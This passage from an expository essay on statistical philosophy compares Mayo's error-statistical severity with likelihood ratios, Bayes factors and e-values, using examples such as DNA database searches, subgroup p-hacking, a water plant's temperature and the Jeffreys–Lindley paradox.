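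DNA matching is a more disputed case. Suppose a random innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a DNA profile found at a crime scene. Police search a database of 10,000 people and find one match. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) describes a frequentist solution that divides the usual likelihood ratio by the number of profiles searched, reducing it from a million to 100. The paper compares the search to an unimpressive card trick in which the magician finds your card by looking through the deck.

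Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, reach the opposite verdict. They think the police need no adjustment, because each person who fails to match is almost certainly innocent, so ruling out more people strengthens the case against the one who matches.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. The ratio of 100 compares "the source is in the database" with "the source is not in the database". If a million people could have left the sample, all equally plausible beforehand, the odds that the source is in the database start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 100 makes them about even.

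One can also start with the person who matched, whose odds of being the source were about one in a million before the search. The match multiplies those odds by a million, and ruling out the other 9,999 people raises them by about 1%, so they are again about even. The search has slightly strengthened the case against this person, as Mayo and Cox claim, but a probability of about one half is too low to convict.

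The drug search is different because the drug may not work for anyone, whereas somebody certainly left the DNA. Ruling out suspects leaves fewer people who could be the source, but finding no effect in 19 subgroups doesn't make an effect in the twentieth more probable. Mayo and Cox make a similar point about Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew that the irregularity was real, so their failed attempts to explain it with Newton's theory made Einstein's success more impressive.

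The DNA argument also depends on the size of the database. If the source isn't in it, a search of 10,000 people produces a false match about 1% of the time. A search of a million people does so 63% of the time, nearly the same as the false-alarm rate for the 20 subgroups. Mayo and Cox avoid this problem by stipulating that both kinds of error are very improbable.

### Which searches count?

Mayo and Cox ask whether a procedure would fairly often report a departure from the null hypothesis even if the null were true. The analysts' search would, so it fails their test. Mayo (2008) applies this reasoning to the present case in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, arguing that finding one impressive subgroup does little to rule out chance if chance alone commonly produces one.

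The criterion treats superficially similar studies differently. A factorial experiment varies several things at once, such as fertiliser, water and light, and tests the effect of each. Mayo and Cox regard these as separate questions that happen to share data, so the p-values need no adjustment. An adjustment is needed if the researchers discard most of the questions and focus on the one with the smallest p-value.

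In a study of several thousand genes, by contrast, some genes almost certainly have an effect, so it isn't very useful to ask how often the search would find something if none did. Instead, researchers usually control the false discovery rate, the long-run proportion of selected genes that have no effect. Mayo and Cox say that estimating a prior from the data may be better still, because it can give each gene its own error rate. This is a notable concession, since it brings a kind of prior into an error-statistical analysis.

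In other cases the criterion is clear but hard to apply. If a completely unexpected pattern turns up, nobody can list all the other patterns that would have attracted attention, so nobody can calculate how often the search would have found one. Mayo and Cox recommend repeating the experiment or looking for other relevant data. A second sample deals with the problem for both camps, because the hypothesis about subgroup 13 is then named in advance.

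Whether an adjustment is needed sometimes depends on why a researcher made a choice. Suppose a researcher plans to relate two quantities by a straight line, then sees that their logarithms would fit a line better. Mayo and Cox require no adjustment if the researcher switched to logarithms because the model fits better, but do require one if the researcher tried both and chose the more significant result. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, considers a case where the logarithms give both a better fit and a smaller p-value. An error statistician then has to find out which of these made the researcher switch, so Barnard's complaint about intentions locked in the experimenter's head applies here too.

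Error statistics therefore has a principled criterion but no set procedure for applying it, because someone still has to decide which tests belong to one search and which answer separate questions. A reader can often avoid the question of motives by asking for the results of every analysis the researcher tried.

### Does searching inflate the error rate?

In p-hacking, a researcher runs several significance tests and reports only those with desirable results, without disclosing the selection or correcting for the number of tests. Most critics say that this inflates the Type I error rate. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that this is true only if one accepts Mayo's view of what the test was.

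Rubin defends the alternative view that the relevant error rate depends on the published claim. If the analysts claim that the drug works in subgroup 13, the null hypothesis is that it has no effect in subgroup 13, and a test of that hypothesis gives a false alarm 5% of the time no matter how many other tests they ran. The 64% figure applies to a different claim, that the drug works in at least one of the 20 subgroups. Rubin considers using it to judge subgroup 13 a fallacy of division, the mistake of applying a property of a whole group to one of its members. Similarly, if officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce only the one positive result, the other 19 tests do not make the positive test less accurate.

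The arithmetic supports Rubin up to a point. If the drug does nothing and the analysts always report the most significant subgroup, they will wrongly report subgroup 13 in only about 3% of trials. But nobody had a special interest in subgroup 13 before the search, and in another 61% of trials the analysts would make the same mistake about a different subgroup.

The trick deck shows what is wrong with judging each claim separately. A normal deck produces the ace of diamonds in 1 draw out of 52, so a test that rejects the normal deck on seeing that card has an error rate of about 2%. By Rubin's reasoning, this rate holds even if the researcher turned the card over first and then chose the ace of diamonds as the grounds for rejection. The rate is valid for someone who would have rejected the normal deck only on an ace of diamonds, but this researcher would have rejected it whatever card came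 up.

Rubin accepts a similar point about the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around a cluster of bullet holes. Rubin says the probability of hitting that target by chance is still a correct hypothetical calculation, but the conclusion that the shooter is skilled is invalid. His approach keeps the 5% figure correct in the same way, by limiting what we can conclude from it about the drug. But someone deciding whether to take the drug needs the equivalent of the conclusion about skill.

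A stronger objection is that the error rate the error statistician relies on may not exist. Someone who keeps testing until a result is significant might stop after two tests in one sample and need 50 in another. The number of tests in hypothetical repetitions is then unknown, and so is the overall error rate. Mayo accepts this and says that severity is low in such cases "because we don't have a clue how to compute it!", which is a reasonable warning but not a measurement of severity.

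Rubin agrees that hidden results can matter. In a cartoon example, researchers test 20 colours of jelly bean, find that only the green ones are associated with acne, and announce that jelly beans cause acne. If the other 19 tests were good enough to detect an effect, Rubin thinks that hiding them biases the case for the general claim. A likelihoodist would agree, because 19 results near zero are strong evidence against an effect shared by all colours. All sides therefore have reason to want the missing results, even though they disagree about whether to call the problem an inflated error rate.

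### Preregistration

Preregistration is meant to show readers whether a search took place. Researchers publish a dated record of their planned hypotheses, methods and analyses, which readers can compare with the final report. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, whose case Rubin sets out, argues that this lets others evaluate "the capacity of a test to falsify a prediction", which is the test's severity. For example, if a plan lists three independent tests at the 5% level and the paper reports only the significant one, a reader can work out that the chance of at least one false alarm was 14%. The minimum severity of a significant result is then 0.86 instead of 0.95.

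A researcher with a vague plan can search the data without breaking the plan. Lakens and colleagues therefore suggest that an ideal plan would include computer code that analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically.

Rubin accepts that a precise plan, strictly followed, helps readers assess severity in Mayo's sense. But Lakens had also appealed to Popper, whose formal measure of severity instead compares how probable a result is given the theory and background knowledge with how probable it is given background knowledge alone. Like a likelihood ratio, this measure doesn't depend on how the researcher chose the theory. Popper also wanted tests to be sincere attempts at refutation, but Rubin reads this as a demand for surprising predictions that conflict with an accepted rival theory, which other scientists can judge without seeing a plan. Popper once required scientists to say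 in advance which results would refute their hypothesis, but Mayo and Cox note that he later dropped this requirement.

Rubin's other argument is more damaging, because it applies to Mayo's own account. Supporters of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison" and allow researchers to depart from it for good reasons. A researcher might plan a Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups have equal variances, and switch to Welch's t-test on finding that they don't. If the study were repeated, other samples would call for other changes that nobody can list in advance. Rubin concludes that the error rate rises by an unknown amount, so readers can't assess severity any better than they could without a plan.

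Such departures are common. The surveys Rubin collects found at least one in 59% to 93% of preregistered psychology studies, 84% of neuroscience articles and 87% of exercise trials with cancer patients. The average across five fields was about three-quarters.

But this argument overstates the rise in false alarms. The formula for multiple tests applies when a researcher can claim success if any one of them is significant. A researcher who chooses between the two t-tests by looking only at how much the groups vary uses only one test on each sample. If each test gives a false alarm in 5% of the samples in which the researcher would use it, the overall rate is also 5%. The rate rises when the choice depends on which test gives the more favourable result, as in the search through subgroups.

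Rubin is right that nobody can verify this for every unforeseen change, so a preregistered study with departures rarely has an exact severity. Lakens suggests that other researchers judge each departure by asking which other analyses would have been defensible and whether they give the same result. Rubin replies, correctly, that this still ignores the changes other samples would have required, but a reader can learn a lot without an exact figure. If the plan names one subgroup and the paper reports another, the reader knows to ask whether the researchers searched through several. If the plan names subgroup 13 and the only departure is a switch to Welch's test, the reader can rule out a search through 20 subgroups, which would have reduced the severity from 0.95 to 0.36.

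## Choosing the rival hypothesis, and the Bayesian version of severity

A researcher can name both hypotheses in advance, report every result, and still get a large likelihood ratio by choosing a weak rival. Van Dongen and colleagues, who think Bayesians can give a better account of severity than Mayo's, show how much the rival matters with the claim that 90% of swans are white. If the rival is that all swans are black, they write, one swan is enough for a stringent test. A white swan has a probability of 0.9 under the claim and 0 under the rival, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. If the rival is instead that fewer than 80% of swans are white, a white swan provides little evidence. They conclude that a test can be severe only relative to a particular rival.

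Mayo draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Severe Testing*. A white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it does very little to show that the proportion of white swans is 90% and not 30% or 60%. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, Mayo compares inferring 90% from one white swan to deciding that a treatment works for at least 90% of people because it worked once. The mistake is to treat data as good evidence for a hypothesis because a rival fits them much worse, when the two hypotheses don't cover every possibility. Mayo calls this the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism.

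One white swan gives the claim "at least 90% of swans are white" a severity of only about 0.1, because if slightly under 90% were white, a randomly chosen swan would be black, and so fit the claim less well, only about 10% of the time. Observing more swans doesn't solve the problem if the rival hypothesis is still "all are black". If only three of ten swans are white, the likelihood ratio for "90% are white" over "all are black" is still infinite, even though "30% are white" has about 30,000 times the likelihood of "90% are white".

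A likelihoodist can reply, as Royall did about the new treatment, that the ratio only compares two hypotheses and doesn't show that the better-supported one is true. But people who use Bayes factors as tests often treat them as evidence for one hypothesis on its own. For example, Van Dongen and colleagues reproduce a standard scale that labels a factor between 10 and 30 "strong evidence for H₁" without mentioning the rival hypothesis.

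Mayo gives an example from the statistician Valen Johnson, who recommends comparing the null hypothesis with the value at the test's cut-off. At the water plant, a test with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would reject a mean of 150 degrees if the sample average reached about 152.6. An average of exactly 152.6 favours a true mean of 152.6 over 150 by a factor of 28. If the two means start out equally probable, 152.6 ends up with a probability of 0.97. Yet the claim that the water is above 152.6 has a severity of only 0.5. The 0.97 depends on assuming that the true mean is either exactly 150 or exactly 152.6.

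Mayo directs this complaint at Bayes factor tests, not at Bayesian inference in general. Gelman similarly objects that these tests assume "a discrete view of the world" in which we must choose between a few models.

### A plant that normally runs at 100 degrees

Van Dongen and colleagues think error statisticians make the opposite mistake by paying too little attention to the rival. An average of 152 gives the claim "above 153" a severity of 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues ask what would happen if the plant's normal temperature were 100 degrees instead of 150. The average would still be significantly too high, and the severity would still be 0.16, because the severity calculation uses only the average, its standard error and the 153 in the claim. But the water would be 52 degrees hotter than normal and one degree short of an emergency, so the engineers should obviously act. Van Dongen and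 colleagues conclude that any theory of severe testing must take account of the normal state of affairs, and that Mayo's doesn't.

Mayo replies that the engineers still test the normal temperature, and that a result this far from 100 would make them suspect their thermometers. But they can't infer a mean of 153 just because 100 fits badly. Mayo sees that inference as a repeat of the mistake about the swan, and points out that the same reasoning would also support 154.

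An average of 152 favours 153 over 100 by a factor of about 10⁵⁸⁷. It also favours 200 over 100 by about 10⁸⁷, because 152 is slightly closer to 200, but nobody would conclude from this that the water is nearly boiling.

The two sides are answering different questions. Van Dongen and colleagues ask whether the emergency temperature explains the readings better than the normal one, and whether the engineers should act. The severity of 0.16 concerns whether the readings rule out a mean of 153 or lower. They don't, and changing the plant's normal temperature doesn't make it any easier to distinguish a mean of 152.5 from one of 153.5 with 100 readings.

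A Bayesian would reach a similar answer to the second question. Suppose one engineer's prior is a bell curve centred on 150 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. After an average of 152, the probability that the water is above 153 is 0.10. At the other plant, suppose the prior is centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 50 degrees to allow for a serious breakdown. After the same average, the probability is 0.15. The normal temperature affects the answer slightly, through the prior, but both engineers should think the water is probably below 153.

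They may still have good reason to shut the plant. A 15% chance of an ecological disaster can justify drastic action, and a cooling system that has let the water get 52 degrees too hot may well let it get hotter. A reader who commented under *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* likewise would "seek shelter" after a deviation of about 50 standard errors, while still denying that there was well-tested evidence for a mean above 153. The plant example therefore shows that the severity of one claim is a poor guide to action, but Mayo treats the choice of action as a separate question.

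### When the rival covers everything else

The obvious remedy for the swan problem is to compare a claim with its denial. Error statisticians already do this when they test "above 150" against "150 or below".

A Bayesian can do the same by averaging. Suppose every proportion of white swans from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand. The average probability of seeing a white swan is then 0.95 if at least 90% of swans are white and 0.45 if fewer are. Seeing one white swan therefore raises the probability of "at least 90%" from 10% to 19%. It favours that hypothesis over its denial by a factor of only 2.1, so the infinite ratio was entirely due to the choice of rival.

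But a rival that covers many possibilities needs prior weights, and these can change the result a great deal. For researchers who count the pieces of evidence for and against a theory, *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) works out the lowest Bayes factor that a defender of the rival could obtain by choosing the weights. If most of the evidence supports the theory, the defender obtains this minimum by putting all the weight on an even split.

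The same method works for the coin that landed heads nine times in 12. Suppose the claim is that the coin favours heads, with equal weight on every chance of heads above 0.5. If the rival puts equal weight on every chance below 0.5, the Bayes factor for the claim is 21. If the rival puts all its weight on 0.5, which is the worst case for the claim, the factor is only 2.7. As the rival's weight moves towards zero, the factor grows without limit, because the rival approaches "the coin never lands heads", the equivalent of "all swans are black".

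Error statisticians also calculate the severity of "the chance of heads is above 0.5" at exactly 0.5, again because 0.5 explains so many heads better than any other value that would make the claim false. Someone who reports the worst-case Bayes factor has therefore adopted part of Mayo's approach, although the factor still doesn't depend on why the tossing stopped.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

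The weights are a bigger problem when the null hypothesis is a single exact value and its rival covers every other value, as in Cornfield's answer to Armitage. Cornfield's prior put a substantial probability on the exact value. That kind of prior came from Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a prior under which a well-established scientific law could have a probability above zero.

Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, analyse a version in which the alternatives follow a bell curve as wide as the variation between single observations. At the plant, that means a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If n is the number of readings and z is the distance of their average from 150 in standard errors, the Bayes factor in favour of 150 is

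$$B = \sqrt{1+n}\; e^{-\frac{z^2}{2(1+1/n)}}.$$

The table shows what happens when the average is always two standard errors above 150, so that the two-sided p-value is always 0.046.

| Readings | Average (°F) | Bayes factor for 150 | Posterior probability of 150 | Severity of "above 150" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.3 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 152.0 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 150.6 | 4.3 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
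| 10,000 | 150.2 | 13.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With 100 readings, a result that is significant evidence against 150 also slightly favours it. With 10,000 readings, an equally significant result favours 150 by 13.5 to 1. This conflict is called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley, who wrote about it in 1957.

The densities explain the reversal. With 100 readings, an average of 152 has a density of 0.054 under the hypothesis that the mean is exactly 150, and 0.039 under the rival. With 10,000 readings, averages cluster ten times more tightly around the true mean, so an average two standard errors above 150 is now 150.2, and its density under the null hypothesis is 0.54. Its density under the rival is still about 0.04, because most of the rival's predictions are spread over tens of degrees however many readings the engineers take. An average of 150.2 is a little surprising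 if the mean is exactly 150, but under the rival a wide range of other averages were about as probable.

Bayesians often conclude that the p-value exaggerates the evidence. Berger and Sellke attribute this to its counting results more extreme than the one observed. They imagine a weighing scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light, so the user knows only that the true reading is above 100. If heavy objects count against the null hypothesis, a stuck scale is stronger evidence against it than a genuine reading of 100. In their view, using a p-value means treating every reading as if the scale had stuck.

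Berger and Sellke also describe an astronomer who looks through old records of tests in which half the null hypotheses turned out to be true. Among the results between 1.96 and 2 standard errors from the null value, the null was true 30% of the time. They calculate that this figure must be at least 22% if the alternatives are spread evenly on both sides of the null. So a researcher who rejects the null at p = 0.05 and expects to be wrong only one time in 20 is badly mistaken, even with a small sample.

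Error statisticians don't interpret the p-value as the probability that the null is true, so they can accept the astronomer's figures, but they object to the prior. Mayo argues that putting half the probability on one exact value protects that value from refutation, which is odd for a test inspired by the wish to test laws. She quotes George Casella and Roger Berger, who in 1987 described such a prior as "biasing the prior in favor of H₀ as much as possible".

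The protection raises the chance of missing small effects. If the true mean is 150.2, about 60% of samples of 10,000 readings will favour 150 by a factor of 8 or more. More readings would eventually reveal the error, but at any sample size, some departures from 150 are so small that the data will usually count as evidence for 150.

As in the earlier example with whole degrees, the result also depends on how widely the Bayesian spreads the alternatives. Berger and Sellke call their own choice of scale "particularly troubling". *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that changing the scale can reverse the conclusion, not just weaken or strengthen it. With the engineers' 100 readings and an average of 152, a standard deviation of 3 degrees for the alternatives gives a Bayes factor of 1.9 against 150. The factor begins to favour 150 at about 7 degrees, reaching 1.4 in its favour at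 10 degrees and 4.1 at 30 degrees.

The paradox goes away if the prior is just the 10-degree bell curve, with no concentration of probability at 150. The probability that the water is above 150 is then 0.98 with either 100 or 10,000 readings, the same as the severity. The disagreement therefore comes from treating one exact value as a serious candidate, and which side is more convincing depends on whether that value is one. A water temperature is not an exact null, but Berger and Sellke give extrasensory perception as a possible example of one.

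They answer that an exact null usually stands for a narrow range around it. It can do so only if the range is narrow compared with the standard error, which is a tenth of a degree after 10,000 readings. Engineers who mean "within half a degree of 150" should state and test that hypothesis. An average of 150.2 then gives "above 150" a severity of 0.98 and "no warmer than 150.5" a severity of 0.999. The water is slightly too warm, but not by enough to matter, and a Bayesian with a smooth prior would agree. The engineers couldn't learn this from a p-value of 0.046 or a Bayes factor of 13.5 alone.

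### Severity as specific prediction

Van Dongen and colleagues accept that a Bayes factor doesn't depend on error rates, and look for severity instead in Popper's idea that a good theory rules out most of what might happen. The psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated this idea with two forecasts for the coming month. One theory predicts rain in Turin on three days, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. If it rains on exactly those days, the more specific theory has done much better. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days from 30, so if the vaguer theory treats them all as equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 4,060.

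Van Dongen and colleagues therefore want researchers to test hypotheses that make specific predictions and differ sharply from their rivals. They measure the value of a planned experiment by its expected absolute log Bayes factor,

$$E\,|\log B| = \sum_y p(y)\,|\log B(y)|,$$

where y is a possible result, B(y) is the Bayes factor it would give, and p(y) is its probability averaged over the two hypotheses. Taking the absolute value counts evidence in either direction. A score near zero means that the experiment will probably reveal little.

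With 100 readings, comparing 150 with 151 gives a score of 0.9 in natural logarithms, or a Bayes factor of about 2.4. Comparing 150 with 153 gives a score of 4.7, or a factor of about 107. The engineers can therefore expect much clearer evidence from the second comparison.

The main example is an imaginary study of military veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Some receive psychotherapy alone, while others receive the same therapy with the drug MDMA. A vague hypothesis holds that therapy alone succeeds for at most 50% of patients and the combination for at least 50%. A specific hypothesis puts the success rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. Each hypothesis is compared with a general model in which every pair of success rates is equally probable. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of these pairs, and the specific one covers 1%.

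In the results they consider, therapy alone succeeds for exactly a quarter of patients and the combination for exactly three-quarters. Both hypotheses fit these results well.

| Hypothesis | Patients per treatment | Bayes factor over the general model | Expected absolute log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 20 | 16.53 | 6.32 |
| Specific | 4 | 4.37 | 1.61 |
| Vague | 20 | 3.89 | 3.14 |
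| Vague | 4 | 2.64 | 1.25 |

The specific hypothesis gets a higher Bayes factor from eight patients than the vague one gets from 40. The Bayes factor for the vague hypothesis can never exceed 4, because that hypothesis covers a quarter of the possibilities. The limit for the specific hypothesis is 100, but results can also count more heavily against it. If both treatments succeeded for 10 of their 20 patients, the results would count against the specific hypothesis by about 15 to 1, while the Bayes factor for the vague one would be exactly 1.

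This explains well why bold predictions are valuable, and it avoids the swan problem because the general model includes every pair of success rates. But a high Bayes factor for a specific hypothesis doesn't mean it has been well tested in Mayo's sense. Under the general model, the results from 40 patients raise the probability of the specific ranges from 1% to only 17%, and that of the vague ranges from 25% to 97%. The specific hypothesis implies the vague one, so it can't be more probable, even though its Bayes factor is four times as high.

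Severity, which measures how well the data rule out the ways a claim could be false, also favours the vaguer claim. With five successes in 20 patients, the claim that therapy alone succeeds for less than 50% has a severity of 0.98. The claim that it succeeds for less than 30% has a severity of only 0.58, because a success rate of 30% would often produce a result this low. The Bayes factor instead measures how much the data raised a hypothesis's odds, which were very low to begin with for the specific ranges.

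Mayo also objects that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test. Someone who takes Meehl's three rainy days from the weather record afterwards can state an equally specific hypothesis with the same likelihood ratio of 4,060, but that hypothesis is no riskier than the trick-deck hypothesis.

The search for contrast has a similar weakness. Comparing 150 degrees with 200 gives an expected absolute log Bayes factor of about 1,250, compared with 4.7 for 150 against 153, but it would be useless to engineers worried about 153. Van Dongen and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the rival reflect the best current scientific knowledge. This is sensible, but it relies on the judgement of researchers who may want an impressive result. Mayo notes that aiming for high Bayes factors serves the researcher's goals without assuring readers that anyone has properly tested the particular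 claim.

### The restated severity principle

Towards the end of their paper, van Dongen and colleagues restate Mayo's severity principle in Bayesian terms. They say there is evidence for a claim if and only if two conditions hold:

- (a) The Bayes factor in favour of the claim exceeds a threshold suited to the context.
- (b) The probability of finding misleading evidence for the claim, if its competitor is true, is low.

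They consider this "exactly what Mayo alludes to". To check condition (b), they recommend a Bayes factor design analysis, in which researchers calculate how often a planned study would give correct, inconclusive or misleading evidence. Suppose a study compares two groups of 36 people, and the true difference between the groups is 0.4 standard deviations. If a Bayes factor of 3 in either direction counts as evidence, the study will wrongly favour no difference 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55.1% of the time. They report that these rates fall to 0.2% and 1% with 190 people in each group.

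Mayo finds two problems with the restatement. The first is that condition (b) covers only the case where the chosen competitor is true, whereas severity requires considering every way the claim could be false. Suppose the engineers at the plant test the claim that the mean is 153 against the competitor 150, with a threshold of 8. An average of 152.2 just meets condition (a). Condition (b) also holds, because only 1.4% of samples would reach the threshold if the mean were 150. But if the true mean were 152, 42% of samples would count as evidence for 153. Under the restated principle, the engineers have evidence that the mean is 153, although the claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.21.

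A Bayesian could make the competitor "any temperature other than 153", but then the rate of misleading evidence would vary with the temperature. It would be 42% at 152 and almost zero at 149, and an average over all temperatures could hide the worst cases.

The other problem is a dilemma about the likelihood principle. Suppose one crew planned to take 100 readings, another kept going until the ratio for 153 over 150 reached 8, and both stopped at 100 with identical readings. If the mean is 150, the first crew's chance of being misled is 1.4% and the second's is about 10%, as before. If "low" in condition (b) means below 5%, only the first crew has evidence for 153. But under the likelihood principle, both crews have the same evidence.

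So condition (b) conflicts with the likelihood principle if it affects the interpretation of a result. Otherwise, once the data are in, the interpretation depends on condition (a) alone. Mayo considers whether the three authors might adopt Royall's position and use condition (b) only for planning, but replies that their only protection would then be the universal bound, which holds under narrow conditions.

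Mayo is right about the principle as written. The words "if and only if" make low error rates a requirement for having evidence at all, and someone who accepts the likelihood principle can't require that.

### Keeping error rates in the design

A Bayesian can consistently keep condition (b) as a rule for designing experiments, as Royall did with his own error rates. The engineers would choose a sample size that makes misleading evidence rare, then report the Bayes factor without adjusting it.

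The drawback is that a badly designed study can still produce strong evidence. If two researchers had identical data and the same Bayes factor of 20, they would have the same evidence even if only one of them had followed the rule. Many Bayesians would accept this, but they could no longer say that a claim must pass a severe test before there is evidence for it.

Design rates can still matter afterwards for a reader who doesn't see the full results. Suppose a report says only that the readings favoured 153 over 150 by a factor of at least 8. With 100 readings, this happens in 79% of samples if the mean is 153 and 1.4% if it is 150, so the report favours 153 by a factor of 56. With ten readings, the same report favours 153 by a factor of only 11. A Bayesian reader should therefore trust the summary from the larger study more. As with the selective report on the 20 subgroups, the summary is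 all the data the reader has. Anyone who knows the actual average can calculate the ratio directly and doesn't need the design.

Herbert Hoijtink and two colleagues proposed choosing the prior so that the Bayes factor would have acceptable error rates. Morey and Rouder (2016), in *Calibrated Bayes Factors Should Not Be Used*, objected that the method amounts to a simple significance test and produces Bayes factors that nobody can interpret. They also found that it can make the Type II error rate arbitrarily high. Their objection doesn't apply to a researcher who controls error rates through the sample size, because the prior can still express what the hypothesis predicts.

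Gelman and Cosma Shalizi take an approach closer to Mayo's. They use Bayesian methods to fit a model, then look for systematic differences between the model and the data. In a commentary on their work, Mayo (2013) quotes their view that such checks "can be understood as 'error probes'" in her sense. A Bayesian who works this way can discover that a model is wrong without having a rival hypothesis. But the method checks whether a model fits, and it doesn't turn a Bayes factor between two hypotheses into a measure of severity.

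Mayo herself recommends reporting severity alongside the Bayes factor. The post *My BJPS paper*, which announced *Severe Testing* in August 2025, suggests that Wagenmakers, who develops Bayesian software for psychologists, might add it. At the plant, the ratio of 4.5 for 153 over 150 would then appear beside the severity of 0.16 for "above 153". Bayesians could report severities without changing their calculations, but those who accept the likelihood principle would deny that these figures add to the evidence.

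None of the three authors replied in the comments under that post. The posts up to December 2025 in Mayo's *Author Archives* mention their criticism of the water-plant example and her answer, but no reply from them to that answer.

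## Using a measure that is both a likelihood ratio and an error guarantee

Printing a severity beside every Bayes factor, as Mayo recommends, would give readers two numbers that measure different things. Some statisticians think one number can largely serve both purposes. An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis much as a likelihood ratio does, and it also limits how often a true null hypothesis will look badly wrong. Grünwald (2025) traces the idea to Herbert Robbins and his students in the late 1960s, after which little happened until four papers revived it in 2019.

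### A bet against the null hypothesis

In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) considers p-values too complicated to explain to a wide audience and proposes that researchers report the outcome of a bet instead. Suppose a bettor who doubts that a coin is fair starts with one dollar. Before each toss, the bettor stakes half of the money on heads at even odds, so heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the bettor neither gains nor loses on average. After nine heads and three tails, the bettor has 1.5⁹ × 0.5³, or about 4.8 dollars.

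This is also the likelihood ratio for a 0.75 chance of heads over a fair coin, because each head is 1.5 times as probable with the 0.75 chance as with the fair coin, and each tail is half as probable. Any likelihood ratio against a simple null hypothesis can be turned into a bet in this way. The ratio's average value is 1 if the null is true, as in the game that compared 153 degrees with 150.

An e-value is the observed value of a statistic E that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 under every distribution P that the null hypothesis allows. The argument that limited how often the engineer's bet on 153 degrees could reach 20 dollars applies to every such statistic, so

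$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[E] \;\ge\; 20\,P(E \ge 20).$$

An e-value of 20 or more therefore occurs at most 5% of the time if the null hypothesis is true. If someone betting against the null turns $1 into $20, either they were lucky or the null is wrong.

An e-process is a running version of an e-value, like the bettor's money after each toss. Its average is at most 1 whenever the bettor stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the data so far. By Ville's inequality, the 5% limit on false positives then applies to all the looks combined. In the simulation by Patra and Jha with 100 looks, an e-value procedure cut the rate of false positives from 37.6% to 2.2%.

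Other methods can stay valid no matter when someone stops collecting data, but *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports that the only admissible ones are based on e-values and e-processes. A method is admissible if no other valid method does at least as well in every case and better in some.

### Null hypotheses that cover many possibilities

A pure likelihoodist can't give a single ratio against the hypothesis that the water is at 150 degrees or below, but a bettor can. Suppose the engineers bet on 153 against 150. If the true mean is 150, the bet pays one dollar on average for each dollar staked. If the true mean is lower, the bet pays less on average, for example five cents at 149. The ratio of 4.5 from the original readings is therefore an e-value against the whole null hypothesis.

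Most Bayes factors with a composite null lack this property. Polson and colleagues explain that such a factor averages 1 only when the true value is drawn from the prior on the null. The engineer in the earlier example expected a successful repair to bring the water down to 140, and gave 150 only 1% of the weight. If the mean is 140, the Bayes factor for the rival, 152, is almost always close to zero. If the mean is 150, the null is still true, but a bettor who bought this Bayes factor for a dollar would get back about $100 on average. The average over both means, weighted by the prior, is 1.

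The t-test Bayes factor is an exception. It applies when the engineers don't know the readings' standard deviation, so even "the mean is exactly 150" is composite. The prior gives equal weight to each doubling of the standard deviation, and the rival's departure from 150 is measured in standard deviations instead of degrees. If every reading were ten times as far from 150, this Bayes factor would not change. Under the null, it therefore behaves the same way whatever the standard deviation is, and Chugg and colleagues report that its average is always 1. A crew may also stop early, but only by a rule that uses the pattern of the readings and ignores how large the deviations are in degrees.

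A more general method, which the statistician Larry Wasserman and two colleagues introduced in 2020, is called universal inference. For observations x₁ to xₙ, it calculates

$$U = \frac{\hat q_1(x_1)\,\hat q_2(x_2)\cdots \hat q_n(x_n)}{\max_{P \in H_0}\, p(x_1,\dots,x_n)}.$$

Each q̂ᵢ is a forecast of one observation from the earlier ones. The denominator is the likelihood of whichever member of the null hypothesis fits all the data best. If some member of the null is true, its likelihood can't exceed that maximum. U is therefore never larger than an ordinary likelihood ratio against the true distribution, and that ratio averages 1.

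In another version, the numerator averages the rivals' likelihoods with prior weights set in advance. For the coin, suppose the null hypothesis is that the chance of heads is 0.5 or lower, and every chance above 0.5 gets equal weight. Nine heads in 12 tosses give an e-value of 2.7, which is the worst-case Bayes factor from the earlier analysis of these tosses. The factor of 21, which came from spreading the null's weight equally below 0.5, is not an e-value, because its average is 7.8 with 12 planned tosses of a fair coin.

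Universal inference works for many problems, but its e-value can be smaller than necessary. When the rival is simple, a construction called the numeraire has the same error guarantee and gives an e-value that is never smaller and sometimes larger. However, recalculating the numeraire as the data accumulate does not generally give an e-process, so it may not allow early stopping.

### The bet has to come before the data

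The bettor's 4.8 dollars depended on choosing 0.75 before the first toss. Choosing the best-fitting chance of heads after seeing nine heads in 12 tosses gives the same ratio, but it isn't an e-value. With a fair coin, the best-fitting ratio after 12 tosses averages about 5.0, so a fair price for that bet would be five dollars. Dividing by that price gives an e-value of 0.95, which is no evidence that the coin is unfair. This correction works only for a fixed number of tosses, because the price rises as the experiment gets longer. Polson and colleagues prove that measures of this kind do not in general give valid e-processes.

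The same rule applies to the trick deck. A person who bets a dollar that all 52 cards are the ace of diamonds, and then draws that card, has an e-value of 52. A bettor with no particular card in mind would have to divide the dollar among all 52 possible trick decks, and would end with one dollar whatever card came up.

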